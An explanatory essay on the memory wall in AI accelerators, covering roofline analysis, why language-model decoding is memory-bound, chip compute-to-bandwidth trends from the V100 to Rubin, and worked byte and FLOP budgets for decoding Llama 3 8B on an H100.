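# The memory wall in AI accelerators and what it means for the cost of sampling from language models

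## How a chip runs a language model, and what limits its speed

The memory wall is the widening gap between how fast processors compute and how fast memory can supply them with data. It limits AI accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that train and run AI models, especially when they generate text. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chip has to fetch a lot of data but does relatively little arithmetic with it. Chip makers have increased arithmetic speed faster than memory speed for years, so a growing part of each new chip sits idle during text generation. One possible way to use that idle part is to generate many answers to the same prompt at the same time.

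### Inside an accelerator

The parts of an accelerator that matter here are its many arithmetic units, a little fast memory on the same piece of silicon, and a much larger, slower main memory next to it. Nvidia's H100 is a convenient example because its figures are public and simple to work with, though it is no longer the company's newest chip. According to NVIDIA (2022), it has 132 nearly identical cores, each with its own 256 kilobytes of memory, and the cores share another 50 megabytes. The main memory is 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The H100 has five stacks.

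Those on-chip memories together hold about a thousandth of what the HBM holds. A large model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, take up many gigabytes, so they have to stay in HBM. On every pass through the model, the chip copies them in piece by piece, uses each piece and then overwrites the copy.

Two numbers describe how fast a chip can run a language model. The first is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOPs) it can do per second. The second is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second it can move between its main memory and its arithmetic units. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s (TFLOP/s) for 16-bit (two-byte) numbers and 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth.

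The second figure, marked with an asterisk, is twice what an ordinary model can get because Nvidia counts operations that the chip skips when half of the weights are zeros in a suitable pattern. Lockwood calculates the real figure in *peak FLOPS* by multiplying 528 matrix units by 1,024 FLOPs per unit per clock tick and 1.83 billion ticks per second, which gives 989 TFLOP/s.

### The roofline rule

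Whether arithmetic or memory sets the pace depends on the job. The relevant property of a job is its arithmetic intensity: the FLOPs it performs per byte it moves to or from main memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, tied this to the two hardware numbers in a rule that engineers still use:

attainable speed = min(peak FLOP/s, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

A job with F FLOPs and M bytes needs F ÷ peak seconds of arithmetic and M ÷ bandwidth seconds of data movement. If the chip does both at once, the job takes whichever time is longer, and dividing F by that time gives the rule. Chips do not always overlap the two perfectly, but even in the worst case, where the times add up, the total is at most twice the longer one, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* (a chapter of a 2025 online textbook from Google DeepMind). On a graph of speed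 against intensity, the rule is a line that slopes up to a flat ceiling, hence the name.

The slope meets the ceiling at the chip's compute-to-bandwidth ratio, which is its peak FLOP/s divided by its bandwidth. For the H100 at 16 bits, that is 989 trillion FLOP/s ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes/s, or about 295 FLOPs per byte. A job with a lower intensity is memory-bound, meaning that bandwidth limits its speed, while one with a higher intensity is compute-bound.

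| Arithmetic intensity (FLOPs per byte) | Attainable speed on an H100 | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 TFLOP/s | 0.2% |
| 1 | 3.35 TFLOP/s | 0.3% |
| 16 | 54 TFLOP/s | 5% |
| 100 | 335 TFLOP/s | 34% |
| 295 and above | 989 TFLOP/s | 100% |

So a task at 1 FLOP per byte can use about 0.3% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Doubling the memory bandwidth would double the task's speed, but adding arithmetic units would not make it any faster.

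The H100's ratio of 295 FLOPs per byte is very high by the standards of scientific computing. In the 2021 tutorial *Introduction to the Roofline Model*, Williams put the typical ratio at 5 to 10 and judged it unlikely to improve. But scientific codes mostly use 64-bit numbers, and at that precision the H100 reaches only 67 TFLOP/s, a ratio of 20. The remaining factor of fifteen comes from low-precision arithmetic on hardware built for matrix multiplication.

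The rule gives upper limits that real programs don't reach. How To Scale Your Model reports that the H100 usually achieves 80–85% of its peak performance, which would lower the break-even point to about 240 or 250 FLOPs per byte if memory ran at its full rated speed. A task at 1 FLOP per byte is so far below the break-even point that memory would still limit its speed.

### Matrix times vector, matrix times matrix

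A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. Most of the model's work is multiplying these vectors by matrices of weights.

When a chip multiplies a matrix by a vector, it uses each weight only once, for one multiplication and one addition. That is 2 FLOPs for a weight that occupies 2 bytes, and the vector is so small beside the matrix that it hardly counts. The intensity is therefore 1 FLOP per byte, which is the 0.3% case.

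When a chip multiplies a weight matrix by B vectors at once, arranged as a second matrix, it still reads the weights from HBM once but uses each weight for B multiplications and B additions. For a weight matrix with D rows and F columns, How To Scale Your Model gives the exact intensity in FLOPs per byte, including the traffic for inputs and outputs, as BDF ÷ (BD + DF + BF). When B is small compared with D and F, this is very nearly B, so an H100 needs to process about 295 vectors together to keep its arithmetic units busy. Smaller matrices need somewhat more; with D and F both at 4,096, the formula gives about 345.

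The number of vectors needed also depends on precision. Storing the weights in 8 bits while still computing in 16 halves their size, and so halves the number of vectors needed. Computing in 8 bits as well doubles the chip's peak speed, which brings the number back to where it was.

The H100's matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, depend on this reuse. *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of the textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives their combined speed as 990 TFLOP/s, against 66 for all the chip's general-purpose arithmetic units. Nvidia publishes little about how tensor cores work inside, but the textbook guesses that each one multiplies two 8×8 blocks in a single tick. If so, each input number is used in eight multiplications, and the core does 1,024 FLOPs on 128 inputs. If a single vector replaces the second block, only one of the block's eight columns is filled, and the rest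 of the grid does nothing useful.

Tensor cores supply well over nine-tenths of the chip's speed, but they would not speed up multiplying a single vector by a matrix in main memory, even if they handled vectors perfectly. HBM can supply data fast enough for at most 3.35 TFLOP/s of this work, and the general-purpose units can already do about twenty times that.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

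Nearly all of today's language models are transformers or close relatives of them. For each token, a transformer multiplies the token's vector by weights, as above, and uses attention to draw on the tokens before it. For attention, the model computes three more vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query with the key of every earlier token, and the closer the match, the more of that token's value it mixes in.

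The chip produces an answer in two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. A thousand-token prompt is a thousand vectors side by side, so even a single user's prompt exceeds the 295 threshold. In decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on all those before it. Decoding a single answer on its own is therefore a series of matrix-vector products.

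Earlier tokens' keys and values never change, so the chip stores them in main memory, in what engineers call the KV cache. Without the cache, it would have to run the entire text through the model again for every new token. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, the attention work would then grow with the cube of the text's length and the rest with its square. With the cache, attention work grows with the square and the rest grows linearly. The cache saves arithmetic, but at each step the chip must still read all the weights and the entire cache to do one token's worth of FLOPs.

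That is why Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe prefill as often compute-bound and decode as memory-bound. The two differ enough that operators often run them on separate servers. Janapa Reddi (2026), in *MLSYS·IM*, reaches the same conclusion for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on H100s, where each chip's memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s limits decode.

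The standard remedy is batching, in which the chip advances a set of sequences together, each by one token per step. The chip reads the weights once for the whole batch, so the intensity of the weight layers rises with the number of sequences, as it did with B above.

Batching does not help attention in the same way, because each sequence has its own cache. If a sequence has S tokens in its cache and the chip processes T new ones together, *How To Scale Your Model* puts the intensity of attention at ST ÷ (S + T). In prefill, S and T are equal, so a thousand-token prompt gives an intensity of 500. In decode, T is 1, so the intensity is just under 1 however long the text. The batch size cancels out of the formula because doubling the number of sequences doubles both the FLOPs and the amount of cache to read. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the research institute imec, likewise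 notes that each user brings a separate KV cache.

A large batch can therefore make the weight layers compute-bound, but attention stays memory-bound. *How To Scale Your Model* describes a batch of 240 sequences, the break-even size for one of Google's chips, as difficult to reach outside bulk work. The caches for all the sequences have to fit in memory, and each user waits longer for every token. Continuous batching, described in *AI: It's All About Inference Now* (Gschwind, 2025), can keep the batch full by starting a new request as soon as an earlier answer ends, instead of waiting for the longest answers to finish.

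### Two senses of "parallel"

Bulk work is common, because much current practice calls for many answers to one prompt. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks among the tokens at random, so repeated runs give different answers. Parallel sampling means drawing many answers independently and at the same time. The simplest use is to generate a few dozen attempts at a problem and keep the best, as judged by a test or a scoring model. Self-consistency takes the most common answer instead, so it needs no separate test or scoring model. Search methods explore several continuations of partial answers.

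Reinforcement learning perhaps requires the most sampling. During training, the model generates batches of complete attempts, called rollouts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, scores each attempt relative to others at the same prompt, so it needs several samples per prompt.

These jobs suit large batches better than chat does. Nobody reads a rollout as it is generated, so a slow step matters less. The samples also share a prompt, which the chip has to prefill only once, and differ only in the tokens generated after it.

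"Parallel" can also refer to producing several tokens of one answer at once, which is different from parallel sampling. Speculative decoding is the best-known method. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, the main model checks all the predictions in one pass, and the software keeps those before the first one the main model rejects. Gschwind reports that speedups of at least two times are common. The gain depends on how often the two models agree, since the work on rejected predictions is wasted.

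A chip uses memory differently when it generates several answers at once than when it checks several tokens of one answer. Suppose it advances eight separate samples, each with a thousand tokens behind it and its own cache. It does about 8 FLOPs per byte of weights it reads, but only about 1 per byte of cache. If it instead checks eight tokens of a single answer after the same thousand, it reads one cache for all eight and does about 8 FLOPs per byte of either weights or cache. Advancing separate samples produces more answers, while checking several tokens together finishes one answer sooner, and a model designed for one may not be good at the other.

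Either way, the chip does more arithmetic for each byte it reads. A chip with a higher ratio of compute to memory bandwidth needs to do more arithmetic per byte to stay busy. Does a rising ratio therefore favour models suited to parallel sampling, and will the ratio keep rising?

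## How fast arithmetic and memory bandwidth have grown

Engineers worried about this gap long before AI accelerators existed. Wulf and McKee (1995) popularized the term "memory wall" in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, a short note about ordinary computer processors. Processors and memory were both getting faster exponentially, but processors had the larger exponent, so the gap between them was also growing exponentially. It was only a nuisance in 1995, but it would eventually determine how fast computers ran, and Wulf and McKee tried to work out when.

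Their sum starts from the average time a processor needs to get a piece of data:

average time = p × (cache time) + (1 − p) × (main memory time)

Wulf and McKee assumed that the cache, the processor's small on-chip memory (unrelated to the KV cache), served 99% of requests. Main memory started out four times slower than the cache. Processors improved by 80% a year and memory by 7%, so the gap widened by a factor of 1.68 each year. After ten years, in 2005, a trip to main memory would take about 725 processor cycles. Even with only 1% of requests going to main memory, they forecast an average access time of 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. At least one instruction in five uses memory, so once the average passes five cycles, a faster processor no longer runs programs any faster.

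Wulf and McKee added that their prediction was "probably wrong too", since earlier forecasts of a halt in computing had all failed on some unstated assumption. TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy* argues that the weak assumption here is the fixed 1% cache miss rate, which better programs and caches can lower. That seems a fair objection for ordinary software, but it has much less force for language models, whose weights are far too big for any realistic cache. Wulf and McKee were also considering the delay of a single request, while an accelerator reading gigabytes in a row depends on bandwidth, which has grown a good deal faster than 7% a year.

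### Estimates of the growth rates

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the most quoted modern figures. It reports that the peak FLOP/s of server hardware rose about 60,000-fold over 20 years, while memory bandwidth rose about 100-fold. These figures imply that the ratio of compute to bandwidth grew about 600-fold, doubling every 2.2 years. Straight lines fitted to the paper's charted data give growth every two years of 3.0× for peak FLOP/s, 1.6× for memory bandwidth and 1.4× for the links between chips.

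Their baseline is the R10000, a general-purpose processor of the 1990s, so the 60,000-fold increase includes the one-time gain from moving to chips packed with matrix units. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by the research group Epoch AI, covers a narrower sample of 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023, all commonly used by machine learning researchers. Epoch found that 32-bit FLOP/s doubled every 2.3 years and bandwidth about every 4.1. At these rates, the ratio of FLOP/s to bandwidth doubles only about every five years.

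Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit FLOP/s of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep widening. The newest estimate comes from Micron, which makes HBM. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, a Micron engineer said that compute grows roughly 3× every two years and HBM bandwidth under 2×, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026).

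Converted to the same units, the estimates look like this:

| Source | Arithmetic counted | FLOP/s, every two years | Bandwidth, every two years | Time for the ratio to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues | Server hardware, 20 years | 3.0× | 1.6× | 2.2 years |
| Tom's Hardware, on Micron's talk | AI compute, period not stated | about 3× | under 2× | under 3.4 years |
| Ma and Patterson | 64-bit, 2012–2022 | 2.4× | 1.8× | 4.5 years |
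| Epoch AI | 32-bit, 2010–2023 | 1.8× | 1.4× | about 5 years |

All four sources show arithmetic growing faster than bandwidth, but their estimates of how much faster differ widely. Over a ten-year forecast, the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth grows about 23-fold if it doubles every 2.2 years and fourfold if it doubles every five years.

Neither of the two slower estimates counts the kind of arithmetic that language models use. AI doesn't need 64-bit numbers, so chip makers now devote little silicon to them. Nvidia lists the 64-bit peak of its newest GPU, Rubin, at 33 TFLOP/s, half the H100's, while Rubin has almost six times the H100's bandwidth. Extending Ma and Patterson's series to 2026 would therefore show the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth falling from 20 to below 2, which could wrongly suggest that the memory wall had disappeared. The 32-bit series is less distorted, but it leaves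 out the tensor cores.

### The record chip by chip

The table below gives peak speeds for the formats that AI uses. All the speeds are dense, so they exclude the doubling from skipping zeros. One PFLOP/s is a thousand TFLOP/s. The last column gives the compute-to-bandwidth ratio, in FLOPs per byte, for each format in turn.

| Chip and year | 16-bit, PFLOP/s | 8-bit, PFLOP/s | 4-bit, PFLOP/s | Bandwidth, TB/s | Memory, GB | Ratio at 16 / 8 / 4 bits |
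|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 0.125 | – | – | 0.90 | 16 or 32 | 139 / – / – |
| Nvidia A100, first version (2020) | 0.312 | 0.624 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 40 | 201 / 401 / 803 |
| Nvidia A100, larger memory (2020) | 0.312 | 0.624 | 1.25 | 2.04 | 80 | 153 / 306 / 612 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 0.989 | 1.98 | – | 3.35 | 80 | 295 / 591 / – |
| Nvidia Blackwell (2024) | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 192 | 313 / 625 / 1,250 |
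| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 8 | 288 | 313 / 625 / 1,875 |
| Google Ironwood TPU (2025) | 2.31 | 4.61 | – | 7.37 | 192 | 313 / 626 / – |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 288 | 313 / 625 / 1,250 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 19.2 | 288 | 208 / 911 / 1,823 |

The A100's 8-bit and 4-bit speeds are for integers. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2021) gives the V100's bandwidth and notes that the chip's tensor cores handled only 16-bit numbers, at eight times its ordinary 32-bit speed of 15.7 TFLOP/s. Some of the Blackwell figures are rounded. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* describes Rubin's 35 PFLOP/s as 3.5 times Blackwell's speed, which puts Blackwell at 10 PFLOP/s. Wccftech describes Rubin's 22 TB/s as 2.8 times Blackwell's bandwidth, which puts Blackwell at about 8 TB/s. Lockwood's rack-level comparison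 works out to about 5 PFLOP/s per Blackwell Ultra GPU in 8 bits and 15 in 4 bits.

The ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth at 16 bits roughly doubled between the V100 and the H100, from 139 to 295. It fell once in between, from 201 to 153, when Nvidia released a larger-memory A100 with the same arithmetic and 31% more bandwidth. The ratio barely changed from the H100 to Blackwell because arithmetic and bandwidth both grew about 2.5 times. Google's and AMD's 2025 chips have almost exactly the same ratio as Blackwell at 16 and 8 bits. Blackwell Ultra has 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than Blackwell but the same bandwidth, so its 4-bit ratio is 50% higher.

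Compared with Blackwell Ultra, Rubin's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth is a third lower at 16 bits, 46% higher at 8 bits and 3% lower at 4 bits. The 16-bit and 8-bit ratios moved in opposite directions because Rubin has only 1.6 times its predecessor's 16-bit speed but 3.5 times its 8-bit speed. Whether Rubin continues the trend therefore depends on the format a model runs in. Its 16-bit ratio is back near that of the first A100.

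Advertised speeds would give a steeper trend than the table does because some of them are sparse figures. The highest advertised 16-bit speed rises from 125 TFLOP/s for the V100, which has no sparse mode, to 624 TFLOP/s for the A100, whose dense speed is 312 TFLOP/s. Rubin's highest advertised speed is 50 PFLOP/s in 4 bits, which Nvidia marks as sparse. Using it gives a ratio of 2,604, compared with 1,823 for the dense speed. The launch claim that Rubin has five times Blackwell's inference speed compares this sparse figure with Blackwell's dense 10 PFLOP/s.

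### Rubin's bandwidth

Rubin's memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s is 2.4 times Blackwell's, the same factor by which Blackwell improved on the H100. Nvidia advertised 13 TB/s for Rubin in 2025 and 22 TB/s by its launch in January 2026, before the figure fell to 19.2 TB/s. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nvidia wanted to catch up with AMD's coming MI450, so it asked memory makers for HBM much faster than the industry standard specifies. SemiAnalysis reported that the suppliers were struggling and expected the first shipments to run at about 20 TB/s.

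Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported at the end of October that Nvidia had quietly edited Rubin's specifications, which now list 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The arithmetic speeds did not change, according to *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, a Hungarian report from PCWPlus. At 22 TB/s, Rubin's ratio of 4-bit arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth would have been 1,591, a clear fall from Blackwell Ultra's 1,875. After the cut, the two chips' ratios are nearly equal.

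The same report gives a larger bandwidth cut for the eight-GPU version of Rubin, from 176 to 130 TB/s in total, or about 16 TB/s per GPU. If those GPUs do as much arithmetic as the ones in the 72-GPU rack, their ratio of 4-bit arithmetic to bandwidth rose to about 2,150.

Most of Rubin's 2.4× gain in memory bandwidth came from doubling the number of data pins, and only a factor of 1.2 came from running them faster. Blackwell's older memory has 1,024 pins per stack, each running at about 7.8 gigabits per second. According to Ma and Patterson's list of HBM generations, a standard HBM4 stack has 2,048 pins running at 8 gigabits per second each, so eight stacks supply about 16.4 TB/s. Nvidia's 19.2 TB/s needs 9.4 gigabits per second per pin, and 22 TB/s would have needed 10.7. The standard doubled the pin count once in the thirteen years the list covers, so expecting another 2.4× from the next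 generation would be optimistic.

If Nvidia had shipped its first plan, with 13 TB/s and about 16.7 PFLOP/s in 8 bits, the ratio of 8-bit arithmetic to memory bandwidth would be about 1,280 FLOP per byte, double Blackwell's. Within roughly a year, the planned ratio for a single chip changed by 30% or more, which a smooth growth curve would not show, mostly because of competition with AMD and what memory suppliers could deliver.

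### Operations per number

Ratios in FLOPs per byte are also hard to compare across years because a byte can hold more numbers on newer chips. Two bytes held one number on the V100 and can hold four on Rubin. When a model's numbers shrink from 16 bits to 4, the chip can do more operations per second, but each byte it reads also contains four times as many numbers.

Multiplying one vector by all the weights of a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 billion FLOPs in any number format. In 16 bits, the chip reads 140 gigabytes, so the arithmetic intensity is 1 FLOP per byte. In 4 bits, it reads 35 gigabytes and the intensity is 4. If the chip's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth were also four times higher in 4 bits, the chip would be exactly as busy in both formats, even though a chart of that ratio would show the wall four times higher.

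The fix is to divide by the numbers that memory delivers per second instead of the bytes. This multiplies the ratio by the size of a number, which is 2 bytes at 16 bits, 1 byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. The next table gives the result for each Nvidia chip in its shortest format. Each vector takes two FLOPs per weight, so half the result is the number of vectors needed to keep the chip busy.

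| Chip | Shortest format | FLOPs per byte | FLOPs per number | Vectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16-bit | 139 | 278 | 139 |
| A100, 40 GB | 4-bit | 803 | 401 | 201 |
| A100, 80 GB | 4-bit | 612 | 306 | 153 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 591 | 591 | 295 |
| Blackwell | 4-bit | 1,250 | 625 | 313 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 4-bit | 1,875 | 938 | 469 |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 1,823 | 911 | 456 |

From the V100 to Rubin, FLOPs per byte rose 13-fold in nine years, doubling about every 2.4 years. FLOPs per number rose 3.3-fold, doubling about every five years. The first rate is close to Gholami and colleagues' estimate and the second is close to Epoch's, even though this set of chips is different and much smaller. I guess that number formats explain much of the disagreement between the published estimates, although the 1990s baseline must account for some of it.

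This result comes from only seven chips and depends on where the series starts. From the 80 GB A100 to Rubin, FLOPs per number doubled every 3.8 years. A doubling time of roughly four to five years seems reasonable. Arithmetic has still clearly outpaced memory bandwidth. A V100 multiplying one vector by a weight matrix in main memory could use 0.7% of its peak arithmetic, and Rubin can use 0.2%.

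Only the part of the speedup that comes from shorter numbers cancels out in this way. Epoch found that tensor cores working in 16 bits ran about eight times as fast, on average, as the same chip's ordinary 32-bit units, and 15 times as fast on the H100. Halving the size of each number lets memory deliver twice as many per second, which offsets only a factor of two. The rest of the speedup comes mostly from units that only multiply matrices, and that part widened the gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth. It happened largely before or with the V100, so the table above doesn't show it, and neither does Epoch's 32-bit series.

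### When weights and arithmetic use different formats

The recalculation assumes that a chip computes in the same format it uses to store the data, but often it doesn't. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes methods that compress weights to 3 or 4 bits with little loss of accuracy. The vectors passing through the model are harder to compress because a few of their entries can be around a hundred times larger than the rest. One common compromise is to store the weights in 4 bits and do the arithmetic in 16 bits.

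On an H100, that reduces the number of vectors needed from 295 to 74. Rubin needs only 52, because Nvidia gave it so little 16-bit arithmetic relative to its bandwidth. This also lowers its maximum speed, since Rubin's 16-bit peak is about a ninth of its 4-bit peak. But for a model that needs 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is the least memory-bound Nvidia GPU since the larger A100.

Shorter number formats cannot keep supplying growth for long. Gholami and colleagues describe 4-bit inference as relatively easy and anything below that as much more challenging, and only two more halvings would take a number from 4 bits to a single bit. Between the V100 and Rubin, peak FLOP/s rose 280-fold while bandwidth in bytes rose 21-fold, or 3.5× against 2.0× every two years. If each halving of the format roughly doubles the peak, removing the two halvings made over that period leaves about 2.6× against 2.0×.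 If formats stopped shrinking, growth in peak FLOP/s would slow considerably, but growth in how many numbers memory can deliver per second would slow by the same factor, so this would not by itself close the gap.

### Bandwidth across all installed chips

Per-chip ratios also don't account for the mix of chips that companies buy. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has reached 70 million TB/s and has been growing 4.1-fold a year. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. These figures suggest that bandwidth across the world's AI chips has been growing faster than arithmetic, but the comparison is rough because the two totals may not cover the same chips or dates, and a count that begins in 2022 grows quickly at first.

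*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), written for Epoch in November, takes a more direct approach with an index that rates chips on their memory and the links between chips as well as on FLOP/s. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) applies the index to chip sales and finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which total 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. An index like this depends on the workload its designer has in mind, and agents put a lot of weight on memory because they reread long histories. For that workload at least, a forecast from 8-bit FLOP/s alone would have predicted a little over half the actual growth factor.

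## What has to be read from memory to produce one token

A chip's compute-to-bandwidth ratio matters only relative to what a model requires. For decode, a few of the model's published dimensions are enough to calculate the bytes the chip reads and the FLOPs it performs.

### Counting bytes and FLOPs

At each decode step, the chip reads all the weights once for the whole batch, plus each sequence's own KV cache:

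bytes per step = weight bytes + batch size × context length × cache bytes per token

Context length here means all the tokens a sequence already has behind it, prompt and answer together. The last term depends on the shape of the model. A transformer is a stack of layers, and in each layer attention runs as several smaller copies side by side, called heads. For every earlier token, the cache holds a key and a value for each head in each layer, so

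cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers with eight key-value heads each. For every token of context, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, this takes 131,072 bytes per token across all layers.

The chip also performs two FLOPs per weight for each sequence. In attention, each query head compares its query with every earlier key and then adds up the matching values. Both operations take a multiplication and an addition per number, which gives

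FLOPs per step = batch size × (2 × weights + 4 × layers × query heads × numbers per head × context length)

Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads, and each group of four shares one key-value head. The next section covers this and other designs that shrink the cache.

Dividing FLOPs by bytes gives the arithmetic intensity of each part. For the weights at 16 bits, it equals the batch size. For attention, the batch size and context length cancel, leaving the number of query heads per key-value head, which is 4 for Llama 3 8B. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) derives the same result. The earlier figure of just under 1 applies when every query head has its own keys and values.

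FLOP counts don't measure these memory reads. Gholami and colleagues ran two models of nearly the same size and FLOP count on an Intel server processor. GPT-2, which generates one token at a time, took much longer than BERT, which processes a whole text at once.

### Llama 3 8B on one H100

Suppose an H100 runs Llama 3 8B at 16 bits, and every sequence has 8,192 tokens of context. The weights take 16.06 GB, according to Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*. That leaves about 64 GB of the chip's 80 GB. Each sequence's cache takes 8,192 × 131,072 bytes, or 1.07 GB, so 59 sequences fit.

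With all 59 sequences in the batch, one step reads 16.1 GB of weights and 63.3 GB of cache. At 3.35 TB/s, those 79.4 GB take 23.7 milliseconds (ms). Each sequence needs 16.1 billion FLOPs for the weights and 4.3 billion for attention. The whole batch needs 1.2 trillion FLOPs, which take 1.2 ms at 989 TFLOP/s. The arithmetic units are therefore busy for about 5% of the step, and the chip produces about 2,500 tokens per second.

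| Batch size | GB read per step | Reading time | Arithmetic time | Arithmetic busy | Tokens/s, whole chip | Tokens/s, each sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1 | 5.1 ms | 0.02 ms | 0.4% | 196 | 196 |
| 8 | 24.7 | 7.4 ms | 0.16 ms | 2.2% | 1,090 | 136 |
| 15 | 32.2 | 9.6 ms | 0.31 ms | 3.2% | 1,560 | 104 |
| 32 | 50.4 | 15.1 ms | 0.66 ms | 4.4% | 2,130 | 66 |
| 59 | 79.4 | 23.7 ms | 1.21 ms | 5.1% | 2,490 | 42 |

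At a batch of 15, the caches together are as large as the weights. Past that point, most of what the chip reads is cache, and each sequence's cache is useful only to that sequence. Each extra sequence adds 0.32 ms of reading and 0.02 ms of arithmetic, so even an H100 with unlimited memory capacity could not exceed about 3,100 tokens per second. At that rate, its arithmetic units would be busy 6.4% of the time.

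These figures are optimistic because they assume that the chip reads at its full rated bandwidth and that the model can fill all 80 GB. By default, the popular open-source serving program vLLM uses only 90% of a chip's memory, which would leave room for 52 sequences.

### What profiling finds

Zadouri and colleagues write that GPU utilisation can drop to 7% during decode, which is close to the 5% above mostly by coincidence. The figure comes from *Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) and appears to be the share of the GPU's slots for groups of threads that were occupied while it ran OPT-1.3B, a small model. A group of threads can occupy a slot while it waits for data, so this is not a share of peak FLOP/s.

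The same experiments test the budget more directly. At a batch size of 512, attention in OPT-1.3B moved 1.51 TB/s, or 93% of the 1.63 TB/s that the test chip (an H100 with 64 GB) could reach. It performed 0.64 FLOPs per byte, compared with 0.61 at a batch size of one. Batching barely changed this ratio, as the formula predicts.

In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to the worked example. They used Llama 3 8B with 8,190 tokens of context on the H100 NVL, which has 94 GB of memory, 3.9 TB/s of bandwidth and a peak of 835 TFLOP/s. At a batch size of one, a token took 5.5 ms, compared with the 4.4 ms that the byte budget predicts. At a batch size of 32, they measured 1.52 ms per token, or about 49 ms per step, compared with a predicted 13 ms. The chip's useful FLOPs were about 0.4% of its peak at the smaller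 batch and 1.6% at the larger one. The budget would have allowed 6% at the larger batch, so the 5% in the worked example is best read as an upper limit, and ordinary software may reach only a third or a quarter of it. *Inference Arithmetic*, an explainer on a personal website, likewise puts real systems running a 70-billion-weight Llama at 20–50% of their theoretical throughput.

One reason is that the H100's matrix instructions process 64 rows at a time, but in decode each sequence supplies only one. The chip fills the empty rows with zeros, which its utilisation counter includes as work. For one weight multiplication at a batch size of one, the counter showed 6.9% of peak, but Siavashi and colleagues calculated that useful work was only 0.11% of peak.

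The time needed to start each operation also slows sampling. At a batch of one, Chen found that an H100 running the similar-sized Qwen-2.5-7B reached 27% of its rated memory bandwidth, while the L4, a cheap Nvidia chip with an eleventh of the bandwidth, reached 81%. The server's main processor has to launch nearly 300 small programs on the GPU for each token, and the H100 finishes each one so quickly that the launches take up a large part of the step. When Chen recorded the launches and replayed them in one go, the H100 ran 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times. The H100 still took 11.8 ms per token, compared with a floor of 4.6 ms, so the replay closed less than a third of the gap. *RPU (2026)*, which proposes a chip designed for decode, measured 32% of rated bandwidth when several H100s shared a model.

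The studies disagree about what limits the speed of attention. Recasens and colleagues found that at the largest batches, attention spent more than half its cycles waiting for data. Siavashi and colleagues used newer attention software and found threads waiting mostly for one another. They conclude that faster memory would not speed attention up, which seems too strong. In their run with 32 sequences, attention took roughly a third of the 49 ms step, or 16 ms, and reading 34 GB of cache takes at least 9 ms on that chip. Memory speed therefore accounts for over half of attention's time, though better software could evidently save some of the rest.

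Recasens and colleagues may in turn overstate how much memory limited their own results. They say throughput levelled off at large batches because memory was saturated. But when they ran two copies of OPT-1.3B on the same GPU, total throughput was 34% higher than with one copy at the largest batch, and about 24% higher than the best single-copy result, which came from combining prefill and decode work in the same pass. The second copy had to read its own weights, so it could not have helped if memory had been busy all the time. It filled the gaps in which the GPU was waiting for the main processor to prepare the next step.

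According to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026), lowering the clock speed of Nvidia's H200 slows prefill, but memory limits the speed of matrix multiplications at any clock speed when decoding a single sequence.

### When decoding is compute-bound

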